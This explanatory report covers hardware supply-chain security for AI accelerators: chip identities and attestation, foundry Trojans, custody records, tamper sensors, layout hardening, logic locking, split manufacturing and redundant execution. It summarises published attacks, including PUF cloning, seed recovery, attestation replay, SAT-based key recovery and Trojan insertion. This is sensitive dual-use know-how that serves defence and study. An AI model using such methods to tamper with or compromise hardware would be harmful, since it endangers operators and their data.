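According to *Using Preformed Resistive Random Access Memory* (2025), the most widely available kind uses SRAM, a type of memory found inside most chips. When an SRAM cell receives power, it settles at 0 or 1 before any program writes to it. Tiny differences between the cell's transistors determine which value it takes, and most cells settle the same way each time. The manufacturer reads this pattern in the factory, a step called *enrolment*. At delivery, the buyer can send a challenge that selects some of the cells and compare the chip's response with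 the enrolled pattern.

The match is rarely perfect, because heat and electrical noise flip a few cells. Suppose a response has 256 bits and each has a 5% chance of flipping. On average, the right chip will differ from its enrolment record in about 13 bits, and another chip will differ in about 128, since its bits agree with the record only by chance. A limit of 60 differences would reliably tell the two apart.

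A cryptographic key has to be exactly right, though, so designers add a *fuzzy extractor*, which uses error-correcting data saved at enrolment to recover the same key every time (*New Family of Stream Ciphers as Physically Clone-Resistant VLSI-Structures*, 2019). Unlike a chip with a fused key, this chip holds no readable secret while it is switched off.

### How attackers have copied identities

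Researchers have cloned physically unclonable functions (PUFs), despite the name. *Physical and Mechatronic Security, Technologies and Future Trends for Vehicular Environment* (2018) describes an attack through the back of the silicon that reproduced one chip's SRAM start-up pattern in another chip. The first copy took about 20 hours of laboratory time, and later ones took less than three.

Some PUFs accept so many challenges that nobody could record every response. One well-known design races two signals through, say, 64 stages, and each bit of the challenge decides whether the signals swap paths at one stage. That allows 2<sup>64</sup> challenges, but in the standard model of the circuit the winner depends on only 65 numbers, which describe the delays. A machine-learning program can estimate those numbers from a sample of responses and predict the rest. *New Family of Stream Ciphers as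 Physically Clone-Resistant VLSI-Structures* cites successful attacks of this kind on many PUFs.

Fused secrets have also leaked. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) describes the hierarchy of keys in AMD's server processors. AMD's root key signs a key for each processor family, and the family key signs a certificate for each chip. The chip calculates its own key by repeatedly hashing a fused secret, the seed, and newer firmware uses fewer rounds of hashing. In simplified form, with versions numbered up to 255, version 10 takes 245 rounds and version 11 takes 244. Nobody can run a hash backwards, so a thief who steals version 10's key can't work out version 11's.

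The software attack on EPYC Milan processors defeated this scheme by recovering the seed, from which an attacker can calculate the key for any version, including unreleased ones. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* explains that AMD had protected the fuses against reading but not properly against writing. In April 2026 AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed.

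That earlier flaw is also a supply-chain problem, because an attacker could use it to load altered firmware into a server before delivery and the server would still start normally. The flaw is in the chip's permanent start-up code, so updates can't remove it. Buyers can use attestation to check which firmware version is actually running, but many never do. For those who don't, AMD's remedy is to rewrite the firmware memory chip with an official image, which is sensible for any server that unknown people may have handled.

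An attacker may not need to copy a key. In the TEE.fail experiments, researchers from Georgia Tech and their colleagues took a genuinely signed attestation from an NVIDIA GPU in another computer and presented it as if it came from their own computer. This mainly endangers remote customers, because a buyer with the GPU in hand can prevent it by plugging the GPU into a trusted computer and blocking every network connection except the one to NVIDIA's certificate service.

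Georgia Tech's researchers suggest that remote customers accept only processors on a list of machines known to be in secure places, or verify where the processor is. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that organisations endorse the machines they manage, so that a key stolen from somebody else's machine is not enough to impersonate one of theirs. Both ideas add a second basis for trusting a machine, alongside the chip manufacturer's signature.

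### A genuine certificate for an altered chip

The greatest weakness of these checks is that they start when the chip receives its key, after the foundry has finished the silicon. Suppose a foundry employee has added a dormant Trojan to a mask. The chips pass their factory tests, the provisioning equipment loads a genuine key into each one, and the manufacturer signs a genuine certificate. At delivery, the chip answers the challenge correctly, and its firmware hashes match the published values because nobody has touched the firmware. The buyer has correctly established that this is the chip the factory shipped, but the checks have not detected the Trojan.

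A PUF doesn't reveal tampering by the foundry, because the manufacturer enrols the chip after the foundry has altered it. The fingerprint could reveal a later change only if that change disturbed the cells or wires that produce the response.

Attestation covers some hardware settings, which is why memory repairs can trigger false alarms. But the chip measures and reports those settings itself, and no hash in the report describes its transistors. A suitably designed Trojan could also interfere with the report.

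*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) considers a manufacturer that helps a spy agency. Together they could issue valid attestations for a fake device, and the protocol would not prevent it. The agency could then add the device to a network of supposedly protected machines, although this would not necessarily let it read data on the machines already there.

Custody records have the same limitation. In comments on a NIST draft, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) wrote that tracing individual chips "alone cannot reliably prevent or detect tampering", especially by skilled and well-funded attackers. The association had an interest in this conclusion because it was arguing against new burdens on its members, but the Trojan example also supports it.

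### Who loads the keys

A certificate also depends on the honesty of the factory that issues it. NVIDIA (2026) describes a root certificate authority for its network switches, an intermediate authority at headquarters, and further authorities for each manufacturing facility. The facility authorities certify the devices directly, so someone who took control of one could certify devices that NVIDIA had never approved. If NVIDIA discovered the fraud, it could revoke that authority, but genuine devices from the same facility would then need new certificates.

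Customers can rely less on the factory for some parts. NVIDIA's ConnectX-9 network card comes with an NVIDIA certificate and has room for customers to add their own, according to the company's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. A data centre could inspect the card, add its own certificate and later use that certificate to detect a swap. The added certificate would not reveal changes that the inspection had missed.

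Certificates can expose surplus chips if the designer controls how many are issued. Suppose the designer orders 10,000 chips and a contractor secretly makes 10,200. If the designer issues 10,000 certificates from its own offices, 200 chips will lack one. But if equipment at the factory certifies every chip that passes its tests, the surplus chips will be certified too. The contractor could also report 200 working chips as defective and sell them with valid certificates, unless the designer revokes the certificate of every chip the contractor claims to have scrapped.

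### Records of who held the chip

A key can identify a chip, but to learn who has owned it, a buyer needs records from each company in the supply chain. NIST published its final framework for such records in September 2026. *Supply Chain Traceability Principles*, by Pease, Wallace and colleagues, describes a way to link records across industries without a central database, while letting companies withhold trade secrets.

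NIST defines separate records for making, assembling, transporting, receiving and installing a part. At the draft stage, NIST's cybersecurity centre explained that each link between records contains the earlier record's address and hash (NCCoE, 2024). A buyer starts with the installed part and follows the links back to its origin. If someone has rewritten an old record, its hash no longer matches the one in the link.

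The hash can expose a changed record but not one that was false or incomplete from the start. For example, a dishonest warehouse could correctly record when a server arrived and left but omit what its staff did to the server in between.

The chain of records also breaks wherever a supplier keeps none or won't share them. A broker who buys genuine surplus parts, for example, may receive no earlier records to pass on. In a talk summarised by SEMI (2026), a chip industry association, Qualcomm's Daniel O'Loughlin said that no single company can see the whole supply chain. The Semiconductor Industry Association notes that a chip can cross up to seven international borders during manufacture. It also complained that NIST's 2025 draft left out fabless companies and ignored the role of contract manufacturers and distributors.

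Records usually track the serial number on a chip's package rather than the silicon inside. A package with a copied serial number therefore inherits the original's history, at least until someone finds two parts with the same number. An AI accelerator's package contains a processor and several memory stacks from different manufacturers, so the package's records may omit much of the history of those components. *Semiconductor Supply Chain & Traceability Effort at NIST* (Lightman, Amberiadis and Rekhi, 2026) says that such packages make traceability more urgent because a buyer has to verify a whole network of contributors.

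Lightman and colleagues also report on a NIST workshop in January 2026. The listed speakers and panellists came from companies including Google, Microsoft, AMD, Intel and Micron, but not from NVIDIA or TSMC. Participants broadly agreed that no company could solve the problem alone, but few wanted to give up their internal systems, and they did not agree on who should pay. Cloud and chip companies aimed to agree on a minimum set of data within about six months, then run a trial that would also estimate the cost.

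As of May 2026, NIST planned to start work on a prototype within a couple of months and would probably hold a workshop on its progress in spring 2027. NCCoE's *Finalized Manufacturing Supply Chain Traceability Meta-Framework* announced the publication of the September framework while its sample software was still under final review. A buyer of AI servers therefore has few custody records to link using the published method.

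### Seals and tamper sensors

A seal can show whether somebody has opened a box if an attacker can't replace the seal with a convincing copy. A random pattern, such as glitter set in varnish, is harder to copy than a printed number. The manufacturer should send the buyer photographs of the pattern separately, since an attacker who controls the shipment could replace any photographs sent with it.

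Other protections physically surround the chip. AMD's bulletin *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port (ICAP)* covers attackers who read secrets through the back of a chip. It advises customers at high risk to consider tamper-evident enclosures, which show visible signs of opening, or tamper-responsive enclosures, which can erase the keys. It also suggests coatings that make the chip harder to remove from its package.

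Sensors inside the chip can detect abnormal voltages or clock signals, but they have to react in time. AMD's *Undervoltage-based Static Side-channel Attacks (“Chypnosis”) on FPGAs* describes an attack on the company's Artix 7 chips. The attacker lowers the voltage so quickly that the circuits stop before they can erase anything, while the memory keeps its contents. The attacker then has unlimited time to extract the contents.

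In November 2026 AMD announced Versal chips with built-in protection for the back of the silicon. Versal chips combine processors with circuits that the customer can configure. AMD bonds a second piece of silicon, containing sensors, over the entire back of the main one. According to the company's press release, reprinted by TechPowerUp as *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, the device will not start if someone tampers with this second piece or removes it.

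Sugue (2026) reports in *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security* that AMD is aiming its Versal chips at customers in defence, infrastructure, finance and data-centre networking. AMD expects to ship samples in the second half of 2027 and start production in the first half of 2028. The announcement doesn't cover AMD's data-centre GPUs.

| Protection | Tampering it addresses | Tampering it misses |
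|---|---|---|
| Seal on the box | Opening the box in a warehouse or in transit | Anything done before packing |
| Enclosure that erases keys | Opening the device in transit, in storage or in use | Changes made before the enclosure was closed |
| Voltage and clock sensors | Attempts to disturb a powered chip or extract its secrets | Trojans already in the silicon |
| AMD's protection for the back | Attacks through the back of the finished chip | Trojans already in the silicon, implants elsewhere on the board |

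Protecting the back of a chip also makes it harder to check whether the foundry added a Trojan. The second piece of silicon has its own wiring, which would probably block an infrared camera. An inspector could still remove this piece to photograph the cells underneath, but the chip would no longer start.

### What AI servers had by late 2026

Device certificates and attestation are already available for leading AI hardware. Intel (2026) offers a service that checks a protected virtual machine and its NVIDIA H100 or B200 GPUs in one procedure. Eclypsium's *Hardware Security for AI Infrastructure* (2026) advertises software that lists the components and firmware in AI servers and compares the firmware with a database of more than 15 million known good images. This is a sales document, and its claims that the software will stop backdoors and implants need independent testing. An inventory taken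 after delivery also can't reveal a replaced part unless the buyer has a trustworthy list from the factory to compare it with.

Neither product gives the buyer a record of everyone who handled a GPU between the foundry and the data centre. Both also share a weakness that *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, identified in commercial security features. Manufacturers don't typically design these features to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access, and TEE.fail later demonstrated that the attacker may not need much money.

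### A GPU bought through a reseller

Suppose a company buys one NVIDIA H100 from a reseller, who bought it from a broker. The company installs it in its own server, which supports confidential computing, and runs the checks with its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate.

| Question | What the buyer can do | What the buyer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a genuine H100? | Check the certificates and a fresh signed report | Strong evidence, unless an attacker has stolen a key or misused a factory's signing authority |
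| Is its firmware official? | Compare the hashes with NVIDIA's published values | Strong evidence for the parts that the GPU measures |
| Is it the unit in the paperwork? | Ask NVIDIA or the original buyer to confirm its identity | Nothing certain if neither will answer |
| Is it unused? | Look for wear and ask when the warranty began | Weak evidence, because a seller can clean a card and repackage it |
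| Who has owned it? | Ask each seller for invoices | A history that the buyer mostly can't verify |
| Has anyone copied its key? | No practical test | Nothing |
| Does its silicon match the design? | Use the tests that leave the chip intact | Limited evidence, since a full microscope inspection would destroy it |

NVIDIA may be unable to supply the missing parts of the card's ownership history. In 2024 CNAS wrote that chip exporters had no reliable way of knowing who held AI chips after export, and a broker has little reason to tell them.

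The buyer would learn even less about a gaming card such as the RTX 5090. NVIDIA's GPU attestation requires a data-centre model, according to *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026). The paper proposes recognising individual cards by small differences in memory timing, which needs no key from the manufacturer. But to confirm where a card came from, the buyer would need a trustworthy measurement taken before the sale, which a reseller is unlikely to have. The method would be more useful after the sale, for example to check that a repair shop had returned the same card.

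If the company bought the H100 directly from NVIDIA, it would have a much shorter ownership history to check, and NVIDIA could send the card's identity separately from the shipment. But the company would still have no better evidence about the silicon.

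## Designing chips that are harder to alter unnoticed

A designer can prepare for tampering before sending the layout file to the foundry. Avoiding look-alike cells is a simple example, and researchers have proposed three more ambitious defences. Layout hardening leaves an attacker little room to add circuitry. Logic locking adds gates that make the chip work only after someone loads a secret key. Split manufacturing has a second plant add the upper wiring, so the foundry that makes the transistors never sees the whole circuit. A company that buys finished AI accelerators can't add these defences itself, so it depends on the designer having done so.

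### Scoring the room a layout leaves

To add a Trojan to a finished layout, an attacker needs free space for its cells, an exposed piece of a critical wire and a route between the two. *ICAS*, by Trippel, Shin and colleagues, turns these needs into three scores that software can calculate from a layout.

The score for free space, called trigger space, records the size of every connected group of empty placement sites, which are the small slots that standard cells fit into. Sites holding filler cells count as empty because an attacker can delete fillers without affecting the circuit.

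Net blockage is the share of a critical wire's surface that other wires or cells already cover. A wire has four sides on its own layer, plus a top and a bottom, so the overall score is

*B* = ⅔ *B*<sub>sides</sub> + ⅓ *B*<sub>top and bottom</sub>.

If neighbours cover 60% of the sides and 90% of the top and bottom, *B* is 70%.

Route distance measures how far each free space is from each exposed wire, relative to the usual length of wires on the chip. A Trojan that must keep pace with the clock can't use a very long connection, because its signal would arrive too late.

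The designer has to mark the most important wires by hand, such as the one that carries a processor's privilege bit. The software then also marks the wires that influence them through up to two layers of gates.

Trippel and colleagues scored more than 60 layouts at 45 nm. Cells typically occupy only 60% to 70% of a layout, because the wires need room. Raising that share to 90% removed many of the larger gaps, but not all. Filling the space around critical wires with extra logic also reduced the number of ways to insert a Trojan, but the layouts that benefited from such defences still had between tens and thousands of them. The smallest Trojan tested, the analog A2 trigger, needs 20 sites, compared with 1,444 for its digital equivalent and 2,553 for a Trojan that leaks a key.

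The scores cover only added circuitry. A layout with perfect scores could still be vulnerable to altered doping or swapped cells, neither of which needs free space. It may also be vulnerable to the Trojans in *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans*, which change an existing cell's internal design to corrupt its output.

### Guard wires

Since some free space always remains, a designer can instead stop the Trojan from reaching its target. In *T-TER*, Trippel, Shin and colleagues (2019) surrounded critical wires with *guard wires*, which carry no signals and only block access. They tested this on the layouts of a processor, an AES circuit and a signal-processing circuit. The guard wires covered the entire surface of every protected wire, leaving nowhere to attach the A2 Trojan. Filling 95% of the placement sites with cells had still left openings.

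The attacker can try to get the guard wires out of the way, but each method leaves a trace:

| What the attacker does | What a tester could detect |
|---|---|
| Deletes a guard wire | Current no longer passes from one end to the other |
| Moves a whole set of guard wires elsewhere | The guard wires pick up less interference from the critical wires |
| Bends a guard wire aside | The wire is longer or has different bends |

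Bending a wire is the hardest change to detect. The tester sends an electrical pulse down the wire and times its reflections, which come from the end and from any bends. A pulse takes

*t* = *L*√*D* / *c*

to travel a length *L*, where *c* is the speed of light and *D* describes the insulation around the wire. On the lowest layers at 45 nm, the smallest useful detour adds 0.28 micrometres. With *D* = 3.9, this delays the pulse by about 1.8 femtoseconds in each direction. (A femtosecond is a millionth of a nanosecond.) The best laboratory equipment has an error of about 2.6 femtoseconds, so the tester has to repeat the measurement and average the results. Trippel and colleagues calculated that 24 measurements would be enough for 99% confidence on any layer.

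They based this on simulated guard wires and other researchers' figures for the equipment, so detecting bent wires is less certain than blocking access. The chip also needs two pins or internal sensors so that a tester can reach the guard wires.

Guard wires slowed the circuits by less than 1% and increased power use by less than 1%. They also added little wiring when only a few wires needed protection, but noticeably more in the AES circuit, where more than 1,000 did. Guard wires are therefore suitable for the circuits that control access to an accelerator's memory, but much less so for its thousands of multipliers, where Heidary and Joardar's ageing attack could swap the inputs of adders.

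### Trojans against hardened layouts

A low score doesn't prove that an attacker would fail. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, by Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues, describes a contest that tested this. Fourteen teams of defenders registered, and four teams, with 23 designers in total, reached the final. They hardened the layouts of six cryptographic circuits, which ranged from about 10,000 to 264,000 cells. Three experts then tried to insert 36 different Trojans. The contest used a realistic 7 nm process created for universities, and no chips were manufactured.

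Each hardened layout had to work at the required speed and obey all the *design rules*, which specify, for example, how close together two wires can be. A foundry may be unable to manufacture a layout that breaks even one rule. Neither side could use filler cells, because they would have made the contest too easy for the attackers.

The defenders shrank the layouts, added useful or harmless cells, rerouted wires and shifted cells to break up the remaining gaps. This was difficult, and about half of their 497 submissions broke at least one of the contest's rules. The winning team removed every group of 20 or more empty sites from a circuit called CAST, whose cells had originally filled only about half of its layout.

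The attackers responded by removing amplifying cells that the circuit could do without and replacing unnecessarily large cells with smaller ones to make room. In their most aggressive mode, they also let the design software move the original cells. This mode placed all 36 Trojans in every team's layouts, but the result nearly always broke design rules or timing limits. One Trojan fitted into the winning team's CAST layout without breaking any design rules.

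After the contest, the attackers improved their methods and tried again on the layouts of the three best teams. They also repaired some of the faulty results by hand to estimate how many could be made ready for manufacture.

| | Methods used in the contest | Improved methods |
|---|---|---|
| Clean insertions without manual repair | 1 of 108 | 18 of 108 |
| Insertions that broke design rules | 96 of 108 | 90 of 108 |
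| Estimated clean insertions after manual repair | About 45% | About 84% |

Each automated attempt took only tens of minutes. The attackers knew which registers held sensitive data and how fast each circuit had to run, which a real attacker would have to work out from the layout. The defenders had no chance to respond to the improved methods, so the 84% is probably higher than it would have been in another round. Even so, the contest is strong evidence against the claim that a sufficiently crowded layout makes insertion impossible.

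With the best defences, power use hardly changed and most layouts became smaller, while the effect on timing varied from team to team. These figures make the defences look somewhat better than they are, because the organisers had deliberately left room for improvement in the original layouts. The main drawback was the designers' time, an estimated 3,240 hours, compared with 1,080 for the attackers.

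Later software has made the defenders' work much faster. *A Zero-overhead Flow for Security Closure* (Eslami, Johara and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that removed every group of 20 or more empty sites from 12 circuits at 45 nm. It moves cells sideways into a gap, or up or down a row if that fails. One circuit needed changes to only 58 cells. An overall score for power, speed, area and wiring worsened by 0.13% on average. But the winning CAST layout had no such gaps either, and the attackers still succeeded by moving cells.

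An attacker who has to move cells also leaves more evidence. In a loosely packed chip, the attacker can insert a Trojan by replacing some fillers, without moving anything else. In a crowded chip, many original cells may end up out of place, which should make the change easier to notice when an inspector compares the chip with its layout file. Hardening may therefore be more useful combined with microscope inspection than on its own. Knechtel and colleagues note that commercial design tools lack these features, so most chips probably don't have them.

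### Locking a chip with a key

Logic locking makes the foundry build a circuit without knowing exactly what it does. The designer adds gates that depend on secret key bits, and a trusted company loads the key after manufacture. With the wrong key, the chip gives wrong answers.

A designer can add a two-bit key to a circuit that outputs 1 when *a* and *b* are both 1, or when *c* is 1. The designer inserts an XOR gate after the part that combines *a* and *b* and connects the gate's other input to key bit *k*<sub>1</sub>. The gate passes the signal unchanged if *k*<sub>1</sub> is 0 and inverts it if *k*<sub>1</sub> is 1. The designer then adds an XNOR gate at the output with key bit *k*<sub>2</sub>. An XNOR gate inverts the signal if its key bit is 0 and passes it unchanged if the bit is 1, so the correct key is *k*<sub>1</sub> = 0 and *k*<sub>2</sub> = 1. The foundry can see both gates, but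 it can't tell which inversions belong to the original circuit if the designer has also rearranged the surrounding logic.

Locking was originally meant more to prevent copying than to stop Trojans. A contractor who secretly makes extra chips can't sell them as working products without the key. This protection fails if the key leaks or an attacker works it out.

### Ruling out wrong keys

*Evaluating the Security of Logic Encryption Algorithms*, published in 2015 by Pramod Subramanyan, Sayak Ray and Sharad Malik, describes an efficient way to find the key. The attacker needs the locked netlist, a working chip that already contains the key, and a *SAT solver*, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions.

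The solver looks for an input on which two possible keys would give different outputs. The attacker tries that input on the working chip and discards every key that would give a different output from the chip's. The solver then repeats the search with the remaining keys. When it can't find another such input, all the remaining keys make the circuit behave identically, and the attacker can use any of them.

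Two inputs are enough for the small example:

| Key (*k*<sub>1</sub>, *k*<sub>2</sub>) | Output when only *c* is 1 | Output when all inputs are 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

The working chip outputs 1 for the first input, which rules out keys starting 0, 0 or 1, 0. It outputs 0 for the second, which rules out keys starting 1, 1. In a large circuit, one well-chosen input can eliminate a huge number of keys at once, so a long key is not necessarily safe. Subramanyan and colleagues found the keys of 418 of 441 locked circuits, and all six locking methods they examined were vulnerable.

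Designers responded in 2016 with SARLock and Anti-SAT, which add a block of logic so that each input rules out very few wrong keys, in SARLock's case only one. A solver might then need about 2<sup>128</sup> inputs to find a 128-bit key. But each wrong key then causes an error on very few inputs, so a pirate could load a wrong key and sell chips that nearly always work. Attackers also learned to recognise the added block, whose output hardly ever changes, and remove it.

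A locking method called SFLL, published in 2017, makes removing the lock less useful. It changes the original circuit so that some outputs are wrong, then adds a unit that corrects them when it receives the right key. Someone who removes the unit is left with the errors. In 2019 Deepak Sirone and Subramanyan defeated the locking on 65 of 80 circuits that used one version of SFLL by analysing the traces it leaves in the netlist. In 90% of the successful cases, they didn't need a working chip.

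Given this record, a designer has little reason to expect a new locking method to stay secure for as long as the chip is in use. An attacker with a finished chip may also be able to read the key from its memory or wires, whatever the locking method. Eslami and colleagues list the need for tamper-proof key storage as a drawback of locking, because such storage is hard to obtain and complicates the layout.

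### Does locking stop Trojans?

Unlike a pirate, a foundry employee who wants to add a Trojan during the first production run can't use the solver attack, because no working chip exists yet. *TroLLoc* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) combines a method designed for this situation with layout hardening.

TroLLoc turns ordinary gates into gates with two possible functions. For example, the foundry sees a locked gate that works as AND if its key bit is 0 and as NAND if the bit is 1. The designer randomly chooses which of several equivalent arrangements to use, so the arrangement gives no clue to the key bit. TroLLoc also locks registers that hold sensitive data, which leaves the attacker unsure whether a signal is the real value or its opposite.

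The software locks these registers first. It then fills the remaining space with more locked gates, starting at wires that rarely change value and would make good triggers. The attacker can't delete these gates like fillers, because the circuit won't work without them. Across 12 circuits at 45 nm, this filled 93.6% to 99.0% of the layout and used keys of 214 to 2,746 bits.

Machine-learning attacks had been good at guessing the keys of earlier methods. One of them, MuxLink, correctly guessed between 69% and 98% of the key bits it attempted in circuits locked with a method called D-MUX. Against TroLLoc, it was right about half the time in most circuits, no better than random guessing. It was right 70% of the time on one circuit, but attempted only 40 of the 241 bits.

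Wang and colleagues also tried to insert nine Trojans from Knechtel's contest into two of the circuits. They tested two versions of TroLLoc, which use different kinds of locking gate.

| | Multiplexer version | XOR version |
|---|---|---|
| Trojans that became harder to insert | 7 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| Of these, Trojans that became impractical | 4 | 6 |
| Average increase in power use | 18.5% | 17.7% |
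| Average timing shortfall, as a share of the clock period | 1.4% | 0.5% |

They counted an insertion as impractical if it broke more than 25 design rules or caused severe timing problems. Knechtel and colleagues similarly found that layouts with more than about 30 violations were too difficult to repair completely. But the trials used the attack methods from the contest, and the improved versions of those methods might do better.

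Using 18% more power would be a serious drawback for an AI accelerator, whose performance often depends on how much heat the data centre can remove. A designer could lock only the most sensitive parts, but that would leave an attacker more room to tamper elsewhere on the chip.

The lack of a working chip is also temporary. A successful accelerator stays in production for years, so a foundry employee could buy one, use it to work out the locking key and prepare altered masks for a later run. Some attackers don't need the locking key at all. To add a Trojan that shuts down the chip, an attacker can connect it to the clock without understanding the locked logic. A Trojan that leaks an encryption key might send some bits inverted, but the attacker could buy a chip, load a known encryption key and see which bits come out wrong. This would reveal the pattern for every chip with the same locking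 key.

Attackers can also target the locking key. In *TAAL* (2021), Jain, Zhou and Guin proposed a Trojan that stays inactive until the key is loaded, then leaks it to an attacker who has a working chip. A foundry employee could insert it without knowing what the rest of the circuit does. Locking can therefore make a targeted Trojan harder to create, especially in the first production run, but it doesn't prevent tampering in general.

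### Splitting the work between two plants

Split manufacturing withholds information from the foundry more directly. An advanced foundry makes the transistors and the lowest metal layers, then a plant that the designer trusts adds the remaining wiring on top. This plant can use an older, cheaper process because the upper wires are wider than the lower ones.

*A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (Perez and Pagliarini, 2020) traces split manufacturing to a proposal from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford around 2006. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, later paid for much of the research. Several groups have made working chips this way, with almost no manufacturing faults and about 5% lower performance.

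The defence assumes that the foundry can't work out the missing connections. But connected cells are usually close together, so an attacker can begin by joining each loose end to the nearest one that fits, which is called a *proximity attack*. *Raise Your Game for Split Manufacturing* (2018) lists further clues that attackers have used. A wire that stops at the edge of the visible layers usually points towards its destination. Attackers can also rule out connections that would make a cell supply too many others, deliver a signal too late, or create a loop in logic that has no memory.

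Suppose the wire from a gate's output breaks off heading right, and there are five unconnected inputs nearby. Two are to the left, one would create a loop and one would overload the gate, so the attacker would choose the fifth.

Researchers measure success by the *correct connection rate*,

*CCR* = Σ *c*<sub>i</sub>*x*<sub>i</sub> / Σ *c*<sub>i</sub>,

where *c*<sub>i</sub> is the number of cell inputs that a loose piece of wire feeds, and *x*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the attacker connects that piece correctly and 0 otherwise. If the attacker correctly connects a piece that feeds three inputs and makes a mistake with one that feeds a single input, the rate is 75%.

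In 2013, Jeyavijayan Rajendran and colleagues reported in *Is Split Manufacturing Secure?* that attackers could recover 96% of the connections. Designers can disguise the clues in the layout by moving cells or rerouting wires, but *Raise Your Game for Split Manufacturing* reports that attackers could still recover 87% of the connections on average after one early defence of this kind.

Li, Patnaik and colleagues (2020), in *Attacking Split Manufacturing from a Deep Learning Perspective*, trained a neural network on layouts whose missing wiring they knew. For each loose end, the network compares the possible partners using distances, electrical limits and pictures of the surrounding wires. It was 1.21 times as accurate as an earlier attack when the split came after the first metal layer and 1.12 times as accurate when it came after the third, and it took less than 1% of the earlier attack's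 time.

Those tests used a set of small circuits from the 1980s, and large layouts are harder to reconstruct. Li and colleagues describe an attack that left hundreds or even thousands of candidates for each connection in industrial designs split after the fourth metal layer. Perez and Pagliarini found the same disagreement throughout the research, with some studies claiming almost perfect reconstruction and others very little success, so a single success rate for split manufacturing would be misleading.

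The share of correct guesses an attacker needs also depends on the goal. Suppose each guess has an independent 96% chance of being right. A pirate who needs 1,000 hidden connections has practically no chance of getting them all right at the first attempt. A saboteur whose Trojan depends on two of them has a 92% chance, or 76% if each guess is only 87% likely to be right. Split manufacturing therefore seems better at preventing copying than at stopping a small, targeted Trojan. It doesn't stop a Trojan that needs only the visible part of the circuit, and it fails completely if someone at the design company gives the attacker the netlist.

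### Why two plants are hard to combine

Splitting the chip lower down hides more connections, but it also makes the two halves harder to join. The trusted plant has to land each of its vias on a wire that the foundry has already made. In simplified form, the wire must be at least as wide as

*W*<sub>via</sub> + 2*m*,

where *W*<sub>via</sub> is the width of the via and *m* is the margin the trusted plant needs on each side for errors in alignment. If an older plant makes vias 100 nanometres wide and needs a margin of 20 nanometres, the wire must be at least 140 nanometres wide. The narrowest wires in leading processes are less than 20 nanometres wide. The designer could enlarge the wires wherever the two halves meet, but this would waste much of the density for which they chose the advanced foundry.

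The manufacturing process also limits where the split can be. In advanced processes, a plant fills each via and the wire above it with metal in a single step, so the same plant has to make both. Standard cells typically use two metal layers, and memory blocks use four or five. Splitting the chip below those layers means redesigning the cells or the memory, and an AI accelerator contains a great deal of memory. These constraints favour a split at a higher layer, where the wires are wide enough but fewer connections are left to hide.

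The designer also has to persuade the foundry to hand over unfinished wafers and find a compatible plant that will accept them. Perez and Pagliarini concluded in 2020 that split manufacturing was not part of the ordinary supply chain. For a leading AI accelerator, a trusted plant would have to be quite advanced to continue from a fairly low layer, which removes much of the reason for splitting the work.

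### Chiplets as a new way to divide a chip

A *chiplet* is a small piece of silicon designed to share a package with others. Dividing a product into chiplets avoids the hardest manufacturing problem, because each piece is finished before a packaging firm connects them. The connections between pieces are much larger than the wires inside them, so one piece can come from a leading foundry and another from an older plant. AI accelerators already use chiplets. AMD's MI300X combines 5 nm pieces for calculation with 6 nm pieces for communication, although TSMC makes both.

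The foundry that makes a chiplet for calculations receives the chiplet's complete layout, including the upper wiring that split manufacturing would hide. It may not know how the chiplets fit together, but it can still recognise the arithmetic units and put a Trojan among them.

The stronger argument for chiplets is that they let a designer keep sensitive functions away from the most advanced foundry. A trusted plant could make a small piece that stores the secret keys, checks firmware and controls which parts of memory each program can use. That piece could be made with an older process, whose larger features would be easier to inspect. In *2.5D Root of Trust* (2020), Mohammed Nabeel and colleagues proposed putting the memory-access checks in the interposer, the layer of silicon that connects the chiplets. If a compromised chiplet tried to read forbidden memory, circuitry made by a different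 foundry would then check the request.

This could stop a Trojan like the one in Dorschel and colleagues' processor from opening the whole system's memory, if every request went through the trusted piece. But the chiplet that runs an AI model still has to receive the model's weights in usable form. A Trojan in that chiplet could change answers or corrupt training without making a forbidden request, and could try to hide stolen data in permitted traffic.

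Dividing the chip also gives a dishonest packaging firm more pieces and connections to tamper with. The designer could have each piece prove its identity with a secret key before the others accept it. This would help against substituted pieces, but not against a Trojan that the foundry built into a genuine one.

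## Using chips that cannot be fully trusted

A data-centre operator can also assume that some of its chips contain Trojans and limit the harm they could do. It can check the chips' results and restrict what they send out. These defences work while the chips are in use, so they can catch a Trojan that stayed dormant through every earlier inspection.

### Comparing chips from different makers

An operator can run the same model on accelerators from two companies and give both the same question. If a word in the question activates a Trojan in one accelerator, the answers will differ, and a simple trusted processor that compares them can raise an alarm. With accelerators from three companies, the processor can also take the majority answer and carry on. *HOACS* (Hossain, Showers and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier system, SAFER PATH, that votes in this way.

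The method assumes that the makers don't collude. Wahby, Howald and colleagues (2016), in *Verifiable ASICs*, consider collusion between foundries a distinct possibility because so few can make advanced chips. Even with collusion, the Trojans in both chips would have to respond to the same trigger with the same wrong answer, since two different wrong answers would still raise the alarm.

Shared suppliers make it easier to put matching Trojans in different companies' chips. An attacker at TSMC could prepare one for each of several companies' accelerators. A licensed design block may be a simpler route, because two rival chips could contain the same block with the Trojan already inside. Both chips could also have been designed with the same corrupted tool or cell library. An operator who wants chips that are independent of each other has to find out who manufactured each one and who supplied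 its design blocks, tools and cell libraries. Operators can learn very little of this from brand names.

Running everything twice also doubles the number of accelerators needed. Repeating a random sample of the work is cheaper. The odds of catching a Trojan this way follow the same formula as for inspecting a random sample of chips. Repeating 1% of jobs gives a 95% chance of catching a Trojan that corrupts 300 results, but only a 1% chance of catching one that an attacker uses once.

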